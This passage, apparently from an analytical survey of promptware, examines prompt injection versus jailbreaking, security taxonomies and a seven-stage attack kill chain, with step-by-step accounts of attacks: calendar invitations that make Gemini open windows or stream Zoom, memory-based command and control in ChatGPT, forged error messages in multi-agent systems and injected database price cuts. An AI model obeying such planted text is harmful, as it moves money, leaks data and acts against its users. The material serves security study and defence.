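Some of the published figures are wrong. The Decoder reports that fees reached $4,500, but that was only the limit, and the price, rising 0.78% with each message, would have taken nearly 800 messages to reach it. It also gives the average cost of a message as $418.93. At that average, the players would have paid about $202,000 in total, and 70% of that is three times the prize. A later article in The Block, *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, gives the price of the final message as $449.22, which is consistent with the rules.

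The contest had no unwilling victim, because the players supplied the money through their fees and the organisers offered it to anyone who could get it. The Block reports that when a round ran out of time, the last person to send a message generally received the largest share and the other players divided the rest. The money was therefore meant to go to players whether or not the agent resisted. Willison's description of the game as "a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive" is more accurate than "heist".

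The OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classifies the case as an incident that caused actual harm to property, but also describes it as an adversarial game. An AI system generated the classification, and the page carries a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The entry adds no independent evidence that anyone suffered a loss they had not agreed to risk.

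Freysa shows that a single typed message can make a model move real money against an explicit instruction, but its one success in 482 messages is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary attacker would succeed elsewhere. The organisers had published the system prompt and source code, which helped the players. They also charged for every attempt, and the fee was more than $400 by the end, whereas a shop's chatbot normally lets people try again for free.

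Players also won the next two rounds. The second, with a prize of $12,920.08, ended much as the first had. In the third, the winner received $20,843.04 for getting Freysa to say "I love you". The model only had to produce a sentence, so even changing a model's answer can be worth money if a payment depends on it.

The AiXBT theft, the other cryptocurrency case that Brodt and colleagues use, did have an unwilling victim, but the attacker had first gained access to the agent's dashboard. Neither case shows an outsider stealing money from an unwilling owner just by typing into an application's ordinary input.

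### Why a direct injection is not the same as a jailbreak

Direct injection and jailbreaking often look alike because both can consist of a user typing a clever prompt into a chatbot. Willison argued against merging them in his March 2024 post *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. He described prompt injection as an attack on an application, which depends on the developer having combined trusted instructions with untrusted text, and jailbreaking as an attack on the model's own safeguards. A person who uses role-play to get bomb-making instructions from a model that has no developer instructions has jailbroken the model without injecting anything.

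IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* also treats prompt injection and jailbreaking as different techniques. Other sources group them together. The security company CrowdStrike lists sophisticated jailbreaks as examples of direct prompt injection. OWASP's 2025 entry defines jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the input causes the model to disregard its safety protocols entirely. Hong and colleagues define jailbreaking so broadly that it would include Goodside's translation trick, an example of prompt injection.

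Direct injection and jailbreaking should stay separate terms because each can occur without the other, as two cases already described show. Goodside's trick was a direct injection, but it needed no jailbreak in Willison's sense because no safeguard stopped GPT-3 from printing a boast. The Morris II worm used a role-play jailbreak, but the jailbreak arrived in an email, so the injection was indirect.

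The distinction also affects who can fix the problem. According to OWASP, developers can reduce prompt injection through system prompts and input handling, but preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. A company that builds an assistant on another company's model can therefore work on prompt injection itself but must rely largely on the model's vendor to prevent jailbreaks.

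In most of the cases in the survey, promptware starts with material written by someone other than the user. The 2024 definition and the kill chain both include a jailbreak, so a reader who takes "jailbreak" to mean "direct injection" could wrongly conclude that promptware always starts with a malicious user.

### How OWASP, NIST and MITRE classify these attacks

None of the three has made promptware a category in the editions discussed here. They also disagree about where jailbreaks belong.

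NIST's 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2, sorts attacks by the attacker's position, so its "direct prompting attack" class includes both jailbreaks and direct prompt injections. Indirect prompt injection is a separate class, for an attacker who controls only some of the material the application reads. MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, sorts by technique. In its 2025 releases, direct and indirect injection are variants of one technique, and jailbreaking is another. An analyst could therefore record the Morris II email in ATLAS as both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. In NIST's scheme, the email is an indirect injection, and "jailbreak" refers to something a main user does.

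SC Media, a security news site, reports that in 2023 OWASP described prompt injection narrowly and linked it closely to jailbreaks. By 2025 OWASP had widened the description and distinguished more clearly between direct and indirect injection. In August, OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its list of risks to LLM applications, which cross-references each risk to the NIST and MITRE frameworks.

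Prompt injection is still first on OWASP's list. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* names the other nine, including disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, poisoned data and misinformation. A promptware attack usually falls under several of the ten. The calendar invitation, for example, enters by prompt injection and can do damage because of excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the new edition.

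OWASP has also widened the prompt injection entry itself. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, reports that the entry now covers attacks across text and other media, persistence in memory, and the amount of damage an agent can do. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide for security testers, adds that a line written into long-term memory counts as input, just as a typed message does. OWASP has therefore kept the older name and extended it to some of the later stages of an attack, whereas Brodt and colleagues want "prompt injection" to mean only the entry stage and "promptware" to cover the whole attack.

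Both approaches allow for an injection that continues to act after the first response. With OWASP's, security staff do not have to learn a new term or decide whether a case qualifies as malware, but the name remains a catch-all, so analysts have to use the other categories to tell one kind of attack from another.

OWASP ranks prompt injection as the top LLM risk based more on practitioners' judgement than on recorded attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. That may be right, but the count could also be low because such attacks are still uncommon.

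## The seven stages of a promptware attack, tested against thirty-six cases

Brodt and colleagues divide a promptware attack into a seven-stage kill chain, which begins when a malicious prompt reaches the model and ends with the harm it causes. They reviewed thirty-six published attacks and recorded which stages each one contained.

### What happens at each stage

| Stage | What goes in | What the attacker gains | Do later stages need it? |
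|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | A malicious prompt, typed in or planted in content the application reads | A place in the context window | Yes, all of them |
| Privilege escalation | Wording that gets past a refusal or a built-in limit | Actions the application would otherwise not take | Only if something would block the request |
| Reconnaissance | Instructions to reveal connected services, data and tools | Knowledge of what this application can do | No |
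| Persistence | Instructions left in memory or in a store the application searches | Further chances to act | Command and control relies on it |
| Command and control | An instruction to fetch new orders from the internet | The ability to change the attack's aim later | No |
| Lateral movement | Instructions to use a link to another application, device or person | Data or victims beyond the first application | Only if the target is elsewhere |
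| Actions on objective | The harmful command itself | Stolen data, money, surveillance or control of a machine | It is the last stage |

One of the attacks on Google's Gemini assistant includes five of the seven stages. The attacker sends a calendar invitation with a malicious prompt in the title, and the prompt enters the context window when the victim asks about upcoming meetings. This is initial access. The prompt gives the assistant a new role, which Brodt and colleagues count as privilege escalation, and tells it to wait for a routine reply from the victim. The attack has persistence because the invitation stays in the calendar, where a later question about meetings may bring the prompt back. When the victim replies, the assistant opens the video-call application Zoom. Moving from the calendar to Zoom is lateral movement, and streaming video of the victim is the objective. The attack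 has no reconnaissance or command-and-control stage.

ChatGPT ZombAI, an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published in October 2024, also has five stages, but they include command and control and not lateral movement. A web page carries the prompt, which overrides ChatGPT's instructions and makes it save a new entry in its long-term memory. In later conversations, that entry makes ChatGPT fetch new commands from a page on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the attacker uses them to steal the user's data.

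The number of stages is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is. Brodt and colleagues relate severity to the application's tools, its permissions and how much it does without human approval. A short attack on an agent that can transfer money may do more harm than a long one on an assistant that can only read a calendar.

### Two departures from the older model

Reconnaissance comes first in Lockheed Martin's kill chain but third in the promptware chain, where the prompt triggers it from inside the application. An attacker who emails a prompt to an AI office assistant may not know whether the assistant can open documents or send mail. But the prompt can get the model to list its tools and choose the next step without further help from the attacker. Brodt and colleagues point out in their Lawfare essay that this depends entirely on whether the victim's model can reason about what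 is in its context window.

Promptware attacks differ less from ordinary intrusions than they seem to. Intruders on a company network also explore it once they are inside, and MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' methods, has a separate category for this, "discovery". Promptware attackers still prepare in advance, as Nassi and colleagues did on their own Gemini accounts. The seven stages don't include this preparation, so an attack can involve weeks of study and still count as having no reconnaissance.

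The other departure is the meaning of "privilege". On an ordinary computer, an intruder escalates privileges by moving from a limited user account to an administrator's, which lets them do things the system previously blocked. A language model has no such accounts. Brodt and colleagues use "privilege" to mean the model's willingness to do things it can do but was trained to refuse.

A jailbreak lets an attacker trigger only the actions that the model had been refusing to take. It gives the application no new permissions, so an email assistant with no tool for deleting files still cannot delete them. The essay's comparison of a jailbreak to gaining an administrator's rights is misleading in this respect.

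### Five stages in January, seven in February

The first version of the paper, from January 2026, had five stages: initial access, privilege escalation, persistence, lateral movement and actions on objective. It treated command and control as the most advanced form of persistence. The February version made command and control a separate stage and added reconnaissance.

Separating command and control from persistence makes sense for defenders. A company that blocks its assistant from contacting unknown addresses can cut off new instructions even if it has not yet found the malicious entry in the assistant's memory.

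Adding two stages to the kill chain also changed the results. In January, Brodt and colleagues listed seven attacks and reported that several studies had already demonstrated "the complete kill chain". By February, no attack completed the longer chain, though the attacks themselves had not changed.

The stage count for at least one attack also fell between January and February. Agentic ProbLLMs, Rehberger's demonstration against Claude, has an entry under all five stages in January's table. The February text describes it as a four-stage chain, although the number of possible stages had risen to seven. The researchers may have had a good reason for the change, but it shows that a case's count depends partly on who reads it and when.

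### What the survey counted

The thirty-six studies and incidents date from February 2023 to January 2026. The table below gives the number of cases by period and by how many stages Brodt and colleagues found in each. The percentages are calculated from their figures.

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three | Four | Five | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
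| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 (58%) |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 15 (71%) |
| All | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 22 (61%) |

No case has six or seven stages. Worms come out highest as a group, with two of the three reaching five.

Some stages after entry are more common than others. Persistence appears in six of the twelve cases from 2024 and twelve of the twenty-one later ones. Lateral movement appears in none of the three cases from 2023, three of those from 2024 and eight of the later ones. Only one of the thirty-six cases shows reconnaissance, and only two, ChatGPT ZombAI and the Reprompt attack on Microsoft Copilot, show command and control through prompts.

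The similarly named ZombAIs and an attack on the coding agent Devin gave the attacker remote control through conventional malware, which handled both persistence and communication with the attacker. Brodt and colleagues rightly exclude these from their count of prompt-based command and control, because the model played no further part once the malware ran.

They conclude that persistence and lateral movement have become "standard components of promptware campaigns". This is arguable for persistence, which appears in a little over half of the recent cases, but lateral movement appears in 38%, too few to call it standard. On this evidence, prompts can carry out reconnaissance and command and control but seldom have.

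The paper's figures do not all agree. The abstract gives at least 21 cases with four or more stages, the introduction gives 15, and the table gives 22. The introduction's figure matches the table's count for 2025–2026 alone, so it may refer to the wrong period. For 2024, the text gives two cases with five stages, but the table gives three. One passage gives five cases of persistence in 2024, and another gives six.

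These slips don't change the overall finding that most of the thirty-six cases have three or four stages. They matter more for comparisons between years, because each of the twelve cases from 2024 makes up about eight percent of that year's total.

### Whether the attacks have evolved

Brodt and colleagues infer that promptware attacks went from two or three stages to "routinely" four or more over three years. Most of that increase came between 2023 and 2024, and only three of the cases are from 2023. After 2024, the average number of stages rose only from 3.75 to 3.95. If the researchers had found one more stage in two of the three-stage cases from 2024, 75% of that year's cases would have had four or more, a higher share than in the period that followed.

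The starting point is also doubtful. The survey credits one of its three cases from 2023, the paper by Greshake and colleagues, with three stages. But that paper demonstrated persistence, command and control, and spread from one user to another, all of which the survey dates to 2024 or later. The researchers used their own test applications, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. In one demonstration, the model fetched new commands from a mock-up of an attacker's server. In another, the model stored part of the malicious prompt in a simple memory. After the researchers reset the model, it followed the prompt again when asked to read its notes. In a third, an email assistant looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the malicious message to them.

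It is fair not to record these as one long attack, because they were separate demonstrations, the one with remote control began with a model that the attacker had already compromised, and the applications worked with prepared content and could not reach real systems. But a case from 2023 can count as showing lateral movement without being part of a longer attack. The artificial setting is not a good reason to leave them out either, because the survey includes the attack by Cohen and colleagues on a shop chatbot that they had built for the purpose.

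By 2024, the products had changed. Greshake and colleagues built their test applications before Bing Chat and ChatGPT's plugins came out, as a guess at what companies might sell later. Rehberger's 2024 attack targeted a memory feature that OpenAI itself had added to ChatGPT. Brodt and colleagues similarly connect the wider range of attack outcomes with the growing permissions and capabilities of LLM applications. The survey is better evidence that prompts can now do more in commercial products than that attackers have become more skilled.

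Any trend in these cases also partly reflects what researchers chose to try next. Brodt and colleagues picked prominent attacks, most of which are demonstrations by researchers or security companies rather than crimes. Someone publishing a new attack has a reason to go further than the last one did, while a thief who can steal a mailbox in one step has no reason to add another. A few people also account for much of the list. At least six of the attacks are Rehberger's, and Nassi co-wrote at least three, including the Zoom attack and the Morris II worm, which have five stages each.

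*SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a study of how attackers construct injections, cites a Google measurement showing that malicious injections on the open web rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This suggests that attackers are making more attempts, but it does not show how many stages those attempts had.

Brodt and colleagues also coded the cases themselves, and some of their decisions are generous. In the Zoom attack, they count two events as four of the five stages. The attacker's one invitation counts as initial access because the assistant reads it and as persistence because it stays in the calendar. The assistant then opens one link, which counts as lateral movement because Zoom is a different application and as the objective because Zoom streams the victim.

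This is acceptable for listing everything the attack achieves, but it is a weaker basis for calling the attack long or assuming that a defender has five separate chances to stop it. A single confirmation step before the assistant opens the link would prevent both the lateral movement and the streaming.

### Whether jailbreaking is a separate stage

Brodt and colleagues accept that an attacker who requests an ordinary action needs no jailbreak. But in the January version of their paper, they call a successful jailbreak "the key" to persistence, lateral movement and the final goal, which cannot be true of an attack that needs none.

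The paper's table seems to include privilege escalation in about 32 of the thirty-six cases, far more than persistence or lateral movement. The table lists 136 stages in total. If every case has an entry and an objective, and the paper's counts for the other four stages are right, the remaining 32 must be privilege escalation.

One reason is that the stage covers several different things. AgentFlayer, an attack on the AI code editor Cursor, fits the stage's name well. Its prompt disguises a request for secret credentials as a request for something harmless, because the model would probably refuse to look for them if asked openly. The jailbreak achieves something the injection alone could not, and better training against disguised requests might stop the attack.

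In ChatGPT ZombAI, by contrast, the privilege escalation consists of overriding the model's earlier instructions, which is hard to separate from the injection itself. The January paper uses the same trick, an order to disregard earlier instructions, as an example of both early prompt injections and early jailbreaks. A single sentence can therefore count as two stages of an attack.

Damianakis and Psounis distinguish injection from jailbreaking much as Willison does. They count making a company's support chatbot recommend a competitor as an injection without a jailbreak, because it breaks the company's rules but doesn't bypass the model's safety training. When they compared earlier classifications with their own, they treated several of the survey's labels for privilege escalation, such as "approval bypass" and "zero-click RAG", as descriptions of the attack's target or of how the text arrived,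 not of how the attacker built the malicious prompt. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, adds retrieved documents to the context window.)

Other techniques bypass limits in the application's code. Some developers restrict how many agents can run in response to a request when the context window contains untrusted text. Attackers avoid this restriction by writing prompts that delay their action until a later request, when it no longer applies. The delay gives the attacker something new, so it belongs in the chain, even though it doesn't overcome a refusal by the model.

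Privilege escalation is therefore a real stage when something would otherwise have blocked the request, but it is optional in general. The survey's main result depends on how this stage is counted. Brodt and colleagues found four or more stages in twenty-two of the thirty-six cases, but that number could fall to as few as nine if they had left privilege escalation out entirely. That test is extreme, since some of the jailbreaks were clearly necessary. A stricter definition would still lower the number, though the amount can't be calculated from the published counts.

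### Other ways to divide the same attacks

AgentFlayer also shows that the stages don't always occur in order. The attacker sends a support ticket to a company, whose software copies it into Jira, a program for tracking work. The ticket stays there until a developer asks Cursor to summarise the open tickets, which brings the prompt inside it into the context window. Brodt and colleagues count this wait as persistence, although it happens before the model has read the ticket. They allow for such cases by cautioning that the chain is not a rigid taxonomy.

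NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, published in September 2025, handles the delay more naturally. Its five stages are recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. The attacker poisons a source by planting text in it and hijacks the model when it later reads that text, so a planted ticket waiting in Jira has reached the poison stage but not the hijack stage.

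NVIDIA's scheme differs from the promptware chain in three other ways. Reconnaissance comes first, as in Lockheed Martin's model, and includes probing the application to learn which guardrails it has and what data it takes in. The scheme has no jailbreaking stage, because "hijack" covers any way the attacker's text comes to control the output. Command and control is part of a loop called "iterate/pivot", in which the attacker, having hijacked an agent, rewrites its goals or poisons more sources. NVIDIA expects this loop mainly in agents that plan for themselves, and omits it from its worked example of a simple application that answers questions from stored documents.

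Later schemes divide attacks differently. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, has six stages. It separates planting the malicious content from the moment it triggers an action, and ends with detection and recovery by the defender. *ChainWatch* (2026) extends the promptware chain to agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It places reconnaissance before the injection, along with a period of harmless behaviour that builds trust so that later requests look normal. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) takes five categories from ATT&CK and adds "context manipulation", which means controlling what the model treats as true.

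In all of these schemes, the attack continues after the prompt reaches the model. They differ on whether reconnaissance comes before or after entry and whether jailbreaking needs its own stage, and the promptware survey is hardest to interpret on the same two points. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) offers a way to use the chain without resolving either question. It maps the parts of a malicious prompt to the promptware stages so that one part can serve several stages and one stage can draw on several parts. An analyst can therefore record that a single calendar invitation provides both entry and persistence without having to treat them as two steps.

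## How a prompt takes control of what an application does

A malicious prompt can reach an application's tools because the model's output controls what the application does next. In a conventional program, the developer writes every branch and the condition for taking it. A shop's website, for example, confirms an order if the payment clears and otherwise shows an error. In an LLM application, the developer still writes the code for each operation, but the model's output determines which operation runs and with what inputs. Anyone who can influence that output can therefore change what the application does without changing its code.

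### An application as a finite state machine

A finite state machine describes a system that is always in one of a fixed number of states. The system's current state and input determine its next state. A turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push then lets one person through and locks it again.

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues described LLM applications in terms of states and transitions. The states are the steps of a task, such as drafting a reply or checking it, and the model's output is the input that moves the application from one step to the next. If *s* is the current step, *c* is the text in the context window, and M(*c*) is the model's output, then the next step is δ(*s*, M(*c*)), where δ stands for the transitions the developer has allowed. In a prompt injection, the attacker writes part of *c*, which influences M(*c*) and therefore which transition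 is selected. Because the injection does not change δ, the attacker can reach only the steps that δ contains.

The model's output often also supplies the input for the next step, such as the recipient's address for an email or the text of a database command. An attacker can therefore do harm without changing the steps the application takes.

Cohen and colleagues tested applications built on "plan-and-execute" frameworks. Such an application gives the model a request, a description of each available tool and some sample plans, and the model returns a list of steps. The application then runs the steps in order, passing earlier results to later steps. This design lets it handle requests that its developer did not foresee. The researchers argued that the design also makes the application especially vulnerable, because the model writes the plan only after the request arrives and the plan usually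 involves several calls to the model. They used "plan-and-execute" loosely, to include applications in which the model chooses one tool at a time.

### The endless loop

In the first of the researchers' two experiments, the attacker knew how the application worked. An attacker might learn this by decompiling an application that stores its prompts on the user's device, or by getting the model to reveal its instructions. The target, an email assistant that answered meeting requests, was built on ReWOO, a plan-and-execute framework. The researchers followed published advice when they built the assistant and the shop chatbot in their second experiment.

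For each incoming meeting request, the assistant planned four steps:

1. Find a free date in the user's calendar.
2. Draft a reply to the email, using that date.
3. Check whether the draft is safe to send and, if not, make it safe.
4. Send the reply.

The loop is inside the third step. If the checker rejects a draft, the application has the model rephrase it and sends the new version back to the checker. The application reaches the fourth step only when the checker accepts a draft.

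The attacker sends a meeting request that contains a malicious prompt. The prompt makes the model write about US politics, which the checker treats as unsafe, and copy the prompt into the draft. The checker rejects the draft, and the application passes it on for rephrasing. When the model reads the copied prompt, it writes about politics and copies the prompt again. The checker rejects that version too, and the process repeats.

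The copying matters because the plan gives the third step only the draft, not the original email. Without a copy of the prompt in the draft, the model would probably have removed the politics and ended the loop. Cohen and colleagues call such text a self-replicating prompt. The Morris II worm uses the same mechanism to spread between mailboxes, but here the prompt only moves between steps within a single application.

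This attack depends on the safety check working correctly. If the checker had missed the political text, the assistant would have sent the attacker a strange reply and stopped.

Each round of the loop takes two calls to the model, one to check the draft and one to rephrase it. Whoever runs the assistant pays for these calls, and the user never gets a reply to send. Cohen and colleagues do not name the model or report a success rate, number of rounds or cost. They call the loop infinite because the state machine has no exit for a rejected draft.

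In practice, the loop would end if the model failed to copy the prompt or the checker accepted a draft. If each round had a 95% chance of leading to another, the loop would last 20 rounds on average, or 40 calls. At 99%, it would last 100 rounds. The researchers recommend limiting the number of calls, which would end the loop sooner.

### The shop's database

Cohen and colleagues designed their second experiment to show that attackers can work out an application's state machine even though most developers do not publish their prompts. The attacker is a customer who knows nothing about how the shop's chatbot works and can only send it messages. The malicious prompt makes the model analyse the application for the attacker. The researchers call this the Advanced PromptWare Threat, after "advanced persistent threat", the security term for a skilled intruder who stays in a network for a long time.

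The chatbot also used ReWOO and had three tools. One wrote an SQL command from the customer's request, another ran the command on the shop's database, and the third turned the result into an answer. The developer's instructions described the database's two tables so that the model could write valid commands. One table listed products and prices, and the other listed customers' names, balances, addresses and phone numbers. If a customer asked for a watch under $200, the model would write a command to find one, and the application would run it.

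The attack had six steps:

| Step | What the model did in the experiment |
|---|---|
| Get past the model's refusals | Took on a role without its usual restrictions |
| Examine the context | Identified itself as an assistant for an online shop |
| List the assets | Listed customers' personal data, but also bank details and medical records |
| List possible harmful actions | Suggested changing prices, altering user data and getting round security measures, among others |
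| Choose one | Chose to change prices |
| Carry it out | Wrote an SQL command to cut every price by 10% |

The model completed all six steps in a single reply. Each answer stayed in the context window, so the model could use it in later steps. The questions did not mention shops or products, so an attacker could try the same message on a different kind of application.

Some of the model's analysis was wrong. The two tables contained no bank details or medical records, so the model seems to have invented these assets. The mistake did not affect the attack, because changing prices required only the product table. An attempt to steal medical records would have failed.

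The model also had less freedom than the description of the attack suggests. Cohen and colleagues write that the attacker does not know the outcome in advance, but their prompt asked for actions that would benefit the customer financially and fit the chatbot's normal output. The attacker therefore chose the kind of harm and left the details to the model.

The application wrote a command, ran it and prepared an answer, just as it would for a customer looking for a watch. Only the content of the command was different. A safeguard that checked whether the application was following its plan would have found nothing wrong.

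The attack also requires the chatbot to have permission to change the database. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a real database might refuse the command, but say they aimed to show that a model could work out a harmful action in an unfamiliar application, and that the database's security is a separate issue. This is reasonable, but the experiment is better evidence that a model can produce a harmful command than that a real shop would lose money. As with the endless loop, they do not name the model or say how often the attack worked.

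### Delayed invocation in Gemini

A year later, Nassi and colleagues demonstrated this kind of control on Google's commercial Gemini assistants. These used a model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash or 1.5 Pro as the orchestrator, with separate agents for the calendar, email, smart-home devices and the phone's own functions. Google had restricted these agents in two ways. Each agent's context window was private, so the orchestrator received only the agent's output. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, so a calendar agent that had read a malicious invitation could not start the smart-home agent itself.

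The researchers got round both restrictions with a technique called delayed invocation, in which the malicious prompt takes effect only after a later message from the user. The attack that opened a window in the victim's home began like the Zoom attack, with a malicious prompt in the title of an invitation. It then worked as follows:

1. The victim asks the assistant about upcoming events, and the orchestrator starts the calendar agent.
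2. The calendar agent returns the list of events, including the malicious title, which enters the orchestrator's context window.
3. The title contains an action and a condition for performing it, which is that the victim sends a certain kind of routine reply. The assistant reads out the events, and nothing else happens yet.
4. The victim replies in the expected way, and the orchestrator starts the smart-home agent, which opens the window.

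Isolating the calendar agent did not help because the attack needed only the agent's output. The agent could not leave out the event's title because the victim had asked about upcoming events. Any agent that reports on emails, invitations or web pages has to pass on some text that strangers wrote.

The restriction on starting agents failed for a different reason. It allows only the orchestrator to start an agent, and in this attack the orchestrator did so, but the rule does not restrict whose text can lead the orchestrator to start one.

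The delay also separates the malicious text from the action. By the time the window opens, the assistant has finished reading the calendar, and the latest message is an innocent one from the victim.

Two of the defences that Nassi and colleagues recommend are therefore weak against delayed invocation. One is to isolate the agents' context windows, which they say Google had already done. The other is to let the assistant start only one agent each time the model runs, but the delay already spreads the agents over two turns. They also suggest preventing the assistant from starting agents after it has read outside data, which should work better against this attack as long as the restriction still applies when the user sends the next message.

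How much an attacker can do this way depends on which agents the orchestrator can start. To delete events, the researchers needed only the calendar agent's tools. On Android phones, they could also use the agent that controls the phone's functions to open other applications and use those applications' permissions. To steal the titles of the victim's meetings, they sent two invitations. One made the assistant write a web address that contained the titles, and the other made it open that address after the victim's next reply.

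Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Besides strengthening the confirmation step, Google says it has tightened its handling of links and improved its detection of injected prompts, so the attacks as published may no longer work.

### When an orchestrator trusts another agent's report

An agent's output also shows whether the agent finished its task or ran into a problem. The orchestrator uses this status to decide which agent to start next, so an attacker who can forge it can redirect the whole system.

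In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested this on the open-source frameworks AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. In the simplest version of their attack, the user asks the system to read a file whose text imitates an error message about how to open it. The file-reading agent passes this on as a real error. The orchestrator then has another agent run the file as a program, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

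In the main test, which began with a malicious web page, the attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs, depending on the framework and how it organised its agents. These are averages across GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, except for Crew AI, which ran only with the two OpenAI models. Simple averages of the paper's per-model figures are mostly higher, at about 49% to 77%, so the researchers may have weighted the runs differently. The older injection templates they tried for comparison succeeded in at most 1% of runs.

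The attack Triedman and colleagues describe fits the usual definition of indirect prompt injection, since the attacker's text is in a page or file that the victim's system reads. They conclude, however, that it is a different kind of attack. The comparison shows that systems which resisted older injections could still act on a false error message.

In one AutoGen configuration, the agents took turns in a fixed order, so there was no orchestrator to manipulate. The attack still succeeded in 58% of runs, the same rate as with AutoGen's most elaborate orchestrator. The agent that ran code always got a turn, and the attacker's text had reached it by then. As with the shop's database, fixing the order of the steps did not protect the data passed between them.

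One agent's refusal did not always stop the attack. In one run, the code-writing agent refused to produce a harmful program. The file-reading agent then wrote one itself, with a warning not to run it, and another agent ran it.

All four models are now old, but *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (September 2026) describes a similar failure with newer ones. The test used MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator in OpenClaw, an agent that can work with a user's files, email and chat accounts. The user asked OpenClaw to free up disk space with an installed add-on, whose script contained destructive commands. Without inspecting the script, the orchestrator delegated the job to an agent that was labelled as a leading model but ran on MiniMax-M2.5. That agent ran the script and reported success, and the orchestrator accepted the report without checking it.

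This is a single run of a staged test, and the damage came from an ordinary malicious script, not from a prompt. It shows only that an orchestrator in 2026 can still accept another agent's report without checking what that agent did.

### How often recent models carry out injected actions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of recent models, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. The scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the model perform a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. In 39 of the scenarios, a program checked whether the model had performed the action.

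The attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The harmful actions were close to what the agent was already doing, so an attacker can do harm with the tools the agent needs for its task. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a malicious email makes the assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

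The competition was in some ways easier than a real attack, because participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn. But the rates also include failed experiments by inexperienced participants, and a real attacker may get many tries. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

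Success can also depend on when the agent reads the malicious text. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and counted an attack as successful if the attacker's chosen value appeared in a tool call. The attack worked in 12 of 20 trials with the text in the first tool result, 4 of 20 in the second, 2 of 20 in the third, and none in the fourth or fifth. The paper treats only the first three positions as part of the agent's normal sequence, so the agent may have finished before reaching text in the last two. With only 20 trials per position, these rates are uncertain.

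Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, compared the channels through which malicious text arrives. They gave an OpenClaw agent working test accounts for email and chat, a browser, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They then ran 169 attacks on each of five models. An attack counted as successful only if it achieved the attacker's goal, such as transferring cryptocurrency or turning off the firewall. Overall success rates ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they varied much more between channels:

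| Where the attack came from | Attacks per model | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% (all five models) | 100% (all five models) |
| Linked code repository | 4 | 50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% (the other four) |
| Document on the computer | 50 | 0% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 50% (GLM-5) |
| Email | 50 | 2% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 20% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% (four models) | 20% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

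The repository attacks provide less evidence about prompts than the others, because the malicious behaviour was in code that the agent downloaded and there were only four such attacks. The choice of model made a large difference when the agent read the malicious text directly. Across documents, emails and tutorials, the attacks succeeded in 1 of 150 cases with Claude Opus 4.6 and 31 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

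Zhao and colleagues found that, in the model's context window, OpenClaw labelled messages from anyone in a group chat as coming from the user, but labelled tool results separately. A stranger in the group could therefore ask for a cryptocurrency transfer, and the model would receive the request as if the agent's owner had made it. The attack worked even when OpenClaw did not allow the stranger to message the agent privately. Models learn to follow the user's instructions, so a model that is better at ignoring instructions in emails and documents may still obey a stranger whose message is labelled as the user's.

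## How promptware persists, receives new orders and spreads

A single injected tool call can do serious harm, but it gives the attacker only one action. The attacker needs to get another prompt into the context window to act again, unless the first prompt persists, fetches new instructions or copies itself into other people's applications.

### Two places where an instruction can wait

Brodt and colleagues divide persistence into two kinds, according to what brings the instruction back.

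In retrieval-dependent persistence, the instruction stays in an ordinary item such as an email, a document or a calendar entry, and does nothing until the application fetches that item. If the attacker hid it in an email about the budget, the application will probably fetch that email when the user asks about the budget, but not when the user asks about train times.

In retrieval-independent persistence, the instruction is stored in the application's long-term memory, such as ChatGPT's "memories" or Gemini's "saved information". The application loads it into every later conversation, whatever the user asks about.

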